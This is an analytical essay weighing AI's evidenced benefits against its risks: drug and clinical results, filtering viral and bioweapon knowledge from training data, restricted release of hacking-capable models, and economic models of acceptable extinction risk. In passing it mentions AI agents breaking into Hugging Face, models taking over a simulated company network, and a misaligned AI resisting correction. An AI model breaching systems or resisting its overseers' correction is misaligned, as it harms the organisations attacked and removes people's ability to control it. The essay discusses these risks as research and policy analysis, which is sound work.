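All of the drug trial results came from narrow systems, with the possible exception of zasocitinib. Zasocitinib got furthest, but it owes the least to recent AI because its development relied heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind.

Rentosertib is a better test, because one AI system picked the protein to target and another designed the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, describe a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With groups this small, the true difference could be much larger or close to nothing.

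Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider record in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* In phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded, far above the usual rate of about half. In phase 2, where most drugs fail, 4 of 10 had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of about 29%, but ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well by luck about a third of the time. So there is decent evidence that AI helps chemists design safer molecules, but hardly any yet that it helps them pick the right biological target.

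With one exception, the evidence for frontier models is more recent and comes from earlier stages of research. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used general language models to read the literature, propose treatments for an eye disease and interpret experiments that people ran. Their best candidate was already a glaucoma treatment, so its safety record could save time, but they had tested it for the new use only in cells.

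*AI-based clinical decision support for primary care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an OpenAI model checking their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. OpenAI helped to run the study, which found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later felt better. Still, this is a benefit from a general system that nobody had built for medicine. It arrived within about a year of the model's release, and a tool that advises doctors can spread much faster than a new drug.

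### Growth and software

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), an economist who once advised President Obama, finds little evidence in national statistics that frontier models have made the economy much more productive. He calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. But GDP includes the cost of building a data centre whether or not anyone benefits from its use.

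A small gain could easily go unnoticed in these figures. An extra tenth of a percentage point of growth would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but nobody could reliably distinguish it from ordinary economic fluctuations. Furman's evidence counts against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it doesn't show that AI has been useless.

Software offers better evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and can release their work in days. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not keep pace either.

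A count of releases misses improvements in quality, and some of the extra code may be for unfinished products. But the flat downloads suggest that a shortage of code was not the main reason people lacked software they wanted. Somebody still has to decide what is worth making, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and AI has sped up those steps much less. Mathematicians face a similar problem with their growing backlog of proofs.

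### Late benefits and missing ones

Critics sometimes point out that AI has cured nothing yet, and defenders reply that cures take time. Both can be right, so the question is what should have happened by now if the defenders were correct.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, and its partners examined a decade of drug trials in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021). Successful drugs took an average of 10.5 years from the start of phase 1 to approval: 2.3 in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 waiting for regulators. Only about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 reached patients.

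The first drug that its makers promoted as designed by AI entered trials in 2020. It didn't succeed, but even if it had, approval would have come in about 2030, assuming that trials and approval take about ten years. On the same assumption, a drug that a frontier model helped find and that entered trials in early 2026 would finish phase 2 in about 2032 and reach patients in 2036. The lack of an approved cure from frontier models is therefore almost no evidence about whether they will produce one.

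The same timetable limits how much a defender of AI research can promise. If AI cut the laboratory work before trials from four years to one, the whole process would take 11.5 years instead of 14.5, about a fifth less time. To speed up medicine much more, AI would have to shorten trials or make fewer drugs fail. If it doubled the success rate in phase 2, twice as many drugs would reach patients from the same number of trials, even if each took just as long.

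Trials can also go much faster with enough determination. In 2020 the first Covid vaccines went from a published genetic sequence to emergency approval in under a year, because governments paid for the stages to overlap and so many people were catching the disease that results came quickly. Money alone can't speed up trials this much for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, since researchers have to wait to see whether patients decline.

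Delay is a weaker excuse in software, which doesn't need anything like a ten-year trial before people can use it. Defenders can reply that companies need years to reorganise around a new technology, as factories did with electric motors. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but the large gains in factory productivity didn't come until the 1920s.

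## Whether useful abilities can be separated from dangerous ones

John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?*, warned readers of Fortune magazine in June 1955 that they could not make technology safe by holding back its most dangerous forms. He had worked on the atomic bomb and by then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. If he was right, none of the four designs for directing AI research would work for long. He gave these reasons:

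1. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs".
2. Governments that try to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. A division between useful and harmful subjects would break down within about ten.
3. A lead of a few years can be valuable in military secrecy, but a ban on harmful techniques has to last.
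4. Countries can gain a military advantage by breaking such a ban, so somebody has to enforce it everywhere. Any authority able to do that would already have resolved the conflicts that make the techniques so dangerous.

The history of nuclear technology only partly supports him. India made the bomb it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. But about 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and only nine have nuclear weapons. Treaties, inspections and the difficulty of making bomb material have kept nuclear power mostly separate from nuclear weapons for far longer than ten years.

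Some dangers also do not require a lasting ban. If attackers could exploit a flaw in a bank's software, the bank needs protection only until it has repaired the flaw, so even a short separation of useful abilities from dangerous ones can be enough if people use the time to fix such flaws.

AI developers can try to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones by limiting what a system can do, what it learns during training, or who may use it.

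### Mathematics and codebreaking

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government and see no immediate threat to the public. They have not named the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

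It is hard to see how anyone could have built the mathematical ability without the codebreaking. Codes such as RSA depend on hard mathematical problems, so a system that gets better at solving such problems may also get better at breaking codes, whatever its developers intended. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, points out that nobody designed or planned the mathematical abilities of current models, which emerged as the models became more capable. The essay, published in August, also rated AI well below experienced mathematicians. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made that rating look dated, but it does not undermine the essay's point about how the abilities arose.

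No published document described the weaknesses, so developers could not have prevented the discovery by deleting such a document from the training data. They would have had to remove the mathematics from which the weaknesses follow, which would have made the models much less useful to mathematicians.

Codebreaking can also protect people, because finding a flaw in a proposed code can keep them from coming to depend on it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and another on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack put any working system at risk. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world is just now choosing new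 codes.

Anthropic published its July results but withheld its methods in December, when people were relying on the codes involved. Both sets of work drew on much the same skill, and a developer cannot train a model to find weaknesses only in codes that nobody uses.

Defenders were lucky that replacements already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, had issued its first post-quantum standards in 2024 because it worried that future quantum computers would break the older codes. The new standards use different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them. If AI had found the weaknesses ten years earlier, defenders would have had no finished standard to switch to.

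### Viruses and the rest of biology

Narrow systems in biology offer better evidence that people can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. A protein language model learns patterns in chains of amino acids, much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. Researchers usually publish these models for anyone to download, and some leave viruses out of the training data. ESM3-open's training data excludes a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

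In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well data filtering works by training the same kind of model with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One task was to predict how a mutation affects a protein, which larger models normally do better. Models trained without viral proteins gained only 36% of the usual improvement from increased size on viral proteins, but 99% on all other proteins.

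A developer can therefore build a model that is good at most of biology and poor at viruses. But performance fell mostly on one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which include HIV, and hardly changed on some others. The tests also measured how well the model predicts proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a risk of harm.

The filter also separates abilities by whether they involve viruses, rather than by whether they are harmful. People who design vaccines and antiviral drugs need a model that is good at viral proteins, so the filter removes the ability that a company looking for an antiviral drug would pay for.

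### Removing dangerous knowledge from training

Training data for general language models is harder to filter because it includes hundreds of millions of documents on nearly every subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest public experiments on filtering such data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological weapons from the training data.

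Their filter had two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. More than 90% of documents passed this check. A small AI model then checked whether the flagged documents were really about the unwanted subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

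O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which a model had to rate each possible answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

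The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models further on text about that subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of this. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times as long as the earlier methods lasted, but only about 1/1,800 of the original training.

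O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The collection of texts and questions they used had cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous one might be much harder to assemble. The later protein experiment supports this explanation, because Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost abilities at modest cost and most of the viral sequences they needed were already public. The cost rose with the size of the model, so the effects of filtering might last longer in much larger models.

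The method has other limits. A filtered model could still use the missing facts if somebody gave it a document containing them. A second safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They also doubt that filtering can remove tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, because precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a general tendency does not depend on any particular fact. The models were also far weaker than the best ones of the time, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

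*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to improve on filtering a subject out of the training data by also suppressing it during training. In a model with 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge then took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. The paper used medicine as the unwanted subject, so the technique can also suppress knowledge that people want.

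*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) starts from an objection close to von Neumann's. Dangerous and harmless biology share words, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so deleting one is likely to damage the other. The paper proposes leaving the dangerous sentences in the training data with a marker in front of them, so that the model can learn both the subject and which questions to refuse. This is promising for a company that keeps its model on its own computers, but much less so for a model that anyone can download, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model.

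### Giving defenders the model first

When developers cannot remove a dangerous ability, they can still choose who gets to use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair security flaws before attackers found them. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and Nvidia joined. Anthropic promised $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security, according to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026). Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can use and change for free, but its maintainers are often volunteers.

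The project soon found far more flaws than people could handle. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a harsh assessment by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed after seven months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked that count against Anthropic's own figures and found it too low, because Anthropic also knew of repairs by maintainers who had never answered its reports. The position on November 2 was:

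| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI, mostly unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reported to open-source maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a published repair | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list | 217 |

Even by the more generous count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. This figure understates the project's benefit, since companies such as Microsoft do not have to announce the flaws they find and fix in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which may explain the tone of its criticism.

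Many of the reports were also poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 of them. Of the 34 published by early November, 19 described no security flaw, six described minor flaws, and nine were still awaiting a decision.

Human checking is the main bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two more years. Anthropic has since offered to send unchecked reports to maintainers who want them, which shifts the work of checking to those maintainers.

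It is hard to tell how much harm the restricted release prevented. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

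OpenAI has taken a similar approach. When it announced the release of its Astra model in September, it at first limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) gives an idea of how strong those abilities are. With their safeguards off, both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, so a real company's network might be harder to take over.

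Restricted access also tends to loosen. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by October, Anthropic had merged Glasswing and another programme for vetted security researchers into one with three levels of access. More defenders can use the models as a result, but Anthropic has more users to vet and more chances of approving someone who will misuse them.

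### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model works only until someone else releases an equally capable one. Open-weight models are the hardest case because anyone can download, change and run them privately.

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculated from general test scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and the best American one by about six. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a larger gap for hacking and cyber defence.

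If Epoch AI's gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it by about early November 2026. The separation may therefore have lasted seven months, compared with the five years von Neumann thought one might last. By early November, maintainers had repaired 629 of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its successors had helped to find in open-source software, but most of the others had not reached the maintainers.

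The companies seem to agree that they have little time. In August, more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Anthropic has also cut the time maintainers get before it makes flaws public, from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). It did so because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The new deadline is realistic given how soon attackers might find a flaw, but it puts more pressure on maintainers who were already struggling to meet the old one.

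A company can gain more time by testing a model long before release, as both companies did with the cryptographic weaknesses. The published gaps compare open-weight models with public ones, so rivals should take longer to match a model that is still secret. But the two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests a third could too, and a thief who copied an unreleased model would catch up immediately.

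### Where separation works and where it fails

Separation works best in biology, particularly in narrow models. A developer of a general model could also filter dangerous facts out of the training data and let trusted scientists look them up in a restricted database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Separation would still need the worldwide enforcement that von Neumann demanded, because one developer who trained on everything and published the resulting model would undo the work of all the others. It may be too late to prevent this for viruses whose sequences are already public. But keeping the most dangerous new virus data out of public collections could make a lasting difference, because Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a virus family to perform well on it and did not readily generalize from other families.

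In software security, restricting access to AI models gives people time to repair flaws, and it helps only to the extent that they use that time to make repairs. AI cannot yet do this work reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely succeeded completely, often closing only some of the routes an attacker could use or changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six hard cases are a small sample. For now, though, paying skilled people to check reports of flaws and write repairs would probably protect more software than keeping the models restricted for another month.

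In cryptography, nobody can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one, but extra time is especially valuable because defenders can finish replacing the weak codes. Once everyone has switched to codes without the weaknesses, an attacker who learns about those weaknesses can read only old messages that somebody has recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than planned. Hospitals, small businesses and the makers of cheap devices will probably need longer. The new codes must also withstand the kind of AI that found weaknesses in the old ones. Claude helped to find a weakness in HAWK, which was designed to withstand quantum computers, before anyone had adopted it.

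Separation is least likely to work for the abilities that could lead to a loss of control. An AI agent that can run an engineering project for days has to make plans, get round obstacles and keep going when something fails. OpenAI's agents needed the same abilities to break into Hugging Face. These abilities do not come from a small set of documents, so developers cannot filter them out of the training data as they can facts about a virus. Restricting access to the agents does not help while they are still inside the laboratory. Developers can watch such agents closely or, as Bengio and Aguirre propose, avoid building very capable systems that act on their own. Avoiding such systems would separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, but it would also rule out much of the work that companies now want agents to do.

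## How much risk the benefits could be worth

If people cannot fully separate AI's useful abilities from its dangerous ones, anyone who wants the benefits has to accept some of the danger. Bostrom got his 97% cutoff by comparing years of life. Several economists have built models that also count wealth and assume that extra money matters less to people the richer they are. Their cutoffs range from almost zero to more than 90%, mostly because they make different assumptions about what wealth, long life and future people are worth.

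### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, about five times the usual US growth rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at the start, and that the survivors then consume the same amount every year.

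Comparing the benefits with the risks requires putting a dollar value on life. US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption, a ratio Jones calls v.

Let g be the growth from one more year of use and δ the chance of extinction in that year. The extra year raises consumption by a share g. It also brings a chance δ of losing something worth v times consumption. People should therefore keep the AI running as long as:

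δ × v < g

The size of the population makes no difference, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger. At the start, the expected loss (δ × v) is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the gain (g) is 10%, so people should switch the AI on. As they get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, or 10.

If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss starts at 12%, which exceeds the gain, so nobody should switch the AI on at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody could measure the danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

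### How quickly wealth loses its value

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people are.

Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. With γ at 1 and Jones's other numbers, v is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, or c is about 55. Growing that much at 10% a year takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. People who valued wealth this way would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

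When γ is 2, the well-being of a year is 7 − 1/c. Life today scores 6, life at twice the consumption scores 6.5, and no amount of money can lift the score above 7. In this case v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. The results for a 1% yearly risk are:

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
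| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones favours values of γ above 1, partly because if γ is 1 or less, an AI that brought infinite wealth would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. He finds this conclusion unappealing, and most people would probably agree. But economists estimate γ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people save, and these may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept.

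The model also uses an American value of life. By Jones's formula with γ at 2, a population that consumed half as much as the average American would value a year of life at only 2.5 years' consumption. Even at a 2% yearly risk, it would run the AI for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Most of the world's people consume even less, and they might reasonably want to take more risk than Americans if the new wealth reached them.

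### Why longer life counts for more

Jones's second model drops the yearly risk. People decide once whether to adopt an AI that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2% to 10% a year for good. Without it, 1% of people die each year, which makes life expectancy 100 years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births. With γ at 2, the value of the future for each person alive today is:

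7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g)

Here r is the discount rate plus the death rate, and g is the growth rate. Without AI, both r and g are 2%, so the value is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI and the same death rate, the value is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the risk of not surviving must be below 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Suppose the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average. Then r falls to 1.5%, the value of the future rises to about 458, and the cutoff to 29%. Almost all of the increase in the cutoff comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would give a cutoff of 26%.

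Wealth has so little effect because it can only shrink the second term, which is already small. Even infinite wealth overnight would raise the first cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer life increases the first term, which represents being alive at all. Jones describes reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change life expectancy.

To justify a 20% risk, a company therefore has to promise much longer lives, because economic abundance would not be enough. Doubling life expectancy is a very large promise. If AI cut the death rate by a tenth, the cutoff for acceptable risk would be just under 10%. Frontier models have helped clinicians make fewer errors, but nobody has shown that they can lower a country's death rate.

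This model calculates what risk would be acceptable instead of relying on an invented risk figure, but anyone who uses it still has to compare the result with an estimate of the actual risk. The 5% median from the AI Impacts survey is almost exactly the cutoff for wealth alone. Irving's 50% is far above even the 29% cutoff. The model also compares AI now with no AI ever, but Jones notes that if safety work can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling.

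### How much to spend on safety

In a second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. Jones starts by comparing AI with Covid, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans. In response, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP through lost economic activity. Many experts put the risk from AI higher than 0.3%.

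If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, that could justify spending 5% to 10% of GDP annually, if the spending worked.

In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and wide ranges for most of the other assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

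These figures give no weight to future generations. When Jones gave them a modest weight, the average rose to 18.4%.

One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. By comparison, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites an estimate that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since then, but Jones's figure is several thousand times the 2020 amount.

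The weak point in Jones's argument is its assumption about how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in his main example, the best amount to spend would be zero. Laboratories might also cancel out some of the gain in safety by building more capable systems. Jones's results are a good reason to spend much more than people do now and to find out which projects work, but a weaker reason to commit $300 billion a year before anyone knows how to use it.

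### When faster science stops being worth it

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. Like Jones and Summers, he imagines a one-year pause, which would leave people somewhat poorer and less healthy later on. A "time of perils", when small groups could design viruses deadlier than any in nature, would also start a year later.

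The model concerns biology, and its cutoffs do not apply to AI. Clancy left out the dangers of AI partly because companies drive that research, whereas he wanted to know whether to speed up the kind of science universities do.

In his preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. To assess the dangers, he relied on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, AI or nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, then debated them within their own group and with the other group, and revised them after each stage.

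As long as civilisation survives, the new dangers hardly change the result. The return is 68 times the benchmark using the superforecasters' figures and 48 times using the biosecurity experts'. It would fall to zero only if engineered viruses killed about 0.13% of the world's people every year, roughly the share that Covid killed in 2021.

The risk of extinction can reverse the result. The experts' forecasts imply a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction for each year in the time of perils, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 625,000. By Clancy's formulas, with the experts' figures, a year of science brings benefits worth about eight days of the whole world's present well-being. The extinction risk outweighs those benefits if the future is worth more than 4,375 times eight days, or about 95 years of present well-being. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth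 more than about 19,000 years.

Someone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries would therefore slow science down if the experts are right and speed it up if the superforecasters are. Someone who expects civilisation to last millions of years, and gives those years full weight, might slow science down whichever group is right.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the experts, the best fifth of these predictors put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. Participants who worried most about AI also gave a much higher chance that an asteroid or another natural disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, which suggests that some of them were pessimistic in general.

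These are fair reasons to doubt the highest forecasts. But skill at predicting colleagues' opinions may not carry over to predicting pandemics, and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. The two groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of 140 after hours of debate, which mostly shows how little anybody knows.

### A cutoff close to zero

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious answer than Jones. They break the probability of doom into a chain of four questions. Will AI that can do all human work arrive? Will it take over the most important decisions? Will its goals be wrong from the start? If they are right at first, will it resist correction when they later go wrong? If each question has a 50% chance of a yes, the probability of doom is 0.5³ + 0.5⁴, or about 19%.

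They then ask how large a risk of immediate extinction would be acceptable. In their main example, AI raises growth to 30% a year, people discount the future by 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. The largest acceptable risk is then 0.28%. They list the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI as 0.38%, so even that estimate is above the cutoff. With γ at 1, the cutoff is 45%, and with γ at 2 it is about 0.001%.

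These extremes come mostly from the value they put on life. Jones chose his formula so that a year of life would be worth six years' consumption, whatever the value of γ. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption relative to the minimum people need to survive. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, a figure that looks more like a yearly income in dollars. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption if γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 years' consumption if γ is 2.

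People don't behave as if that were true, since they drive to work and take dangerous jobs for modest pay. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model, the cutoff in Growiec and Prettner's main example is about 16%. That is still below many estimates of the risk, but more than 50 times the published cutoff.

Their results on spending are more robust. Even with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They could afford this because, at the assumed growth of 30% a year, the remaining eighth would match today's consumption in about seven years.

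*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that models like these assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, and don't examine whether it would have reasons to help them. If such a system might leave people alone, the probability of extinction would be lower than the probability of misalignment. The acceptable risk of extinction would stay the same, but more AI projects might fall below it.

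### A tenth of the people, or a tenth of a chance

Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Bostrom's simplest model does too. Jones acknowledges that many people see a great difference between the two, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for the difference. A group can recover from some deaths because the survivors can have children, but it cannot recover if everyone dies at once. Evolution should therefore favour creatures that fear a shared disaster more than an equal number of separate deaths.

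They suggest that discounting the future more steeply could represent this extra fear, but that does not work well for an immediate risk. In their main example, raising the discount rate from 1% to 3% slightly increases the acceptable risk, from 0.22% to 0.28%, whereas a greater fear of extinction ought to reduce it.

A more direct way is to subtract an extra loss for the end of humanity, on top of the individual deaths. In Jones's model with longer lives, the future without AI was worth 325. Counting the end of humanity as a further loss of 325 lowers the cutoff from 29% to 17%, and counting it as nine times that lowers the cutoff to about 4%. We can't use markets or surveys to settle how large this extra loss should be, but anyone who thinks it is zero has to regard the two kinds of disaster as equally bad.

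### What future people are worth

Giving more weight to future people should make everyone more cautious, and in Jones's model it does when AI brings only wealth. With γ still at 2, discounting the future much less lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for an AI that brings infinite wealth. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does.

When the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff instead rises from 30% to 91%. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows half a percentage point faster every year forever. After a thousand years, it would be about 150 times as large as it would have been otherwise. People who accept the 91% risk are gambling mostly for a larger population and only partly for longer lives.

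Jones offers a simpler example without that feature, in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. The population then doubles, so someone who wants to maximize total well-being would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the only choice is between AI now and AI never. If people could wait a century and get the same medicine with far less danger, Bostrom's 2003 argument for delay would apply, because nearly all future generations would still live longer.

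Discounting can also hide an outcome that most people would reject. In Growiec and Prettner's main example, people would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so no sooner than 196 years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after that date has only about 0.28% of the weight it would have if it began today, which is the same figure as their cutoff for immediate extinction. A person born 200 years from now might well find it indefensible to discount the future this way.

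In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises a different problem for those who count future people as much as present ones. If the danger is high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe now achieves less than it seems to, because another will probably follow. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. Humanity can expect a vast future only if it eventually becomes much safer than it is now.

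### Growing out of danger

Economic growth might make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that most earlier models treat halting technological progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves people exposed to it indefinitely. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner. It also makes people richer, and richer people will sacrifice more for safety. Risk might therefore rise at first and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high.

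For example, suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, and that people need 100 years of research at today's pace to make them harmless. The total risk is 39%. If research goes twice as fast, the danger lasts 50 years and the total falls to 22%. But if the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk, the total is about 39% again.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention two exceptions. Acceleration can increase the total risk if governments fail badly enough, or if the acceleration is itself dangerous. They are also writing about faster progress across the whole economy, whereas a company training a frontier model speeds up one technology.

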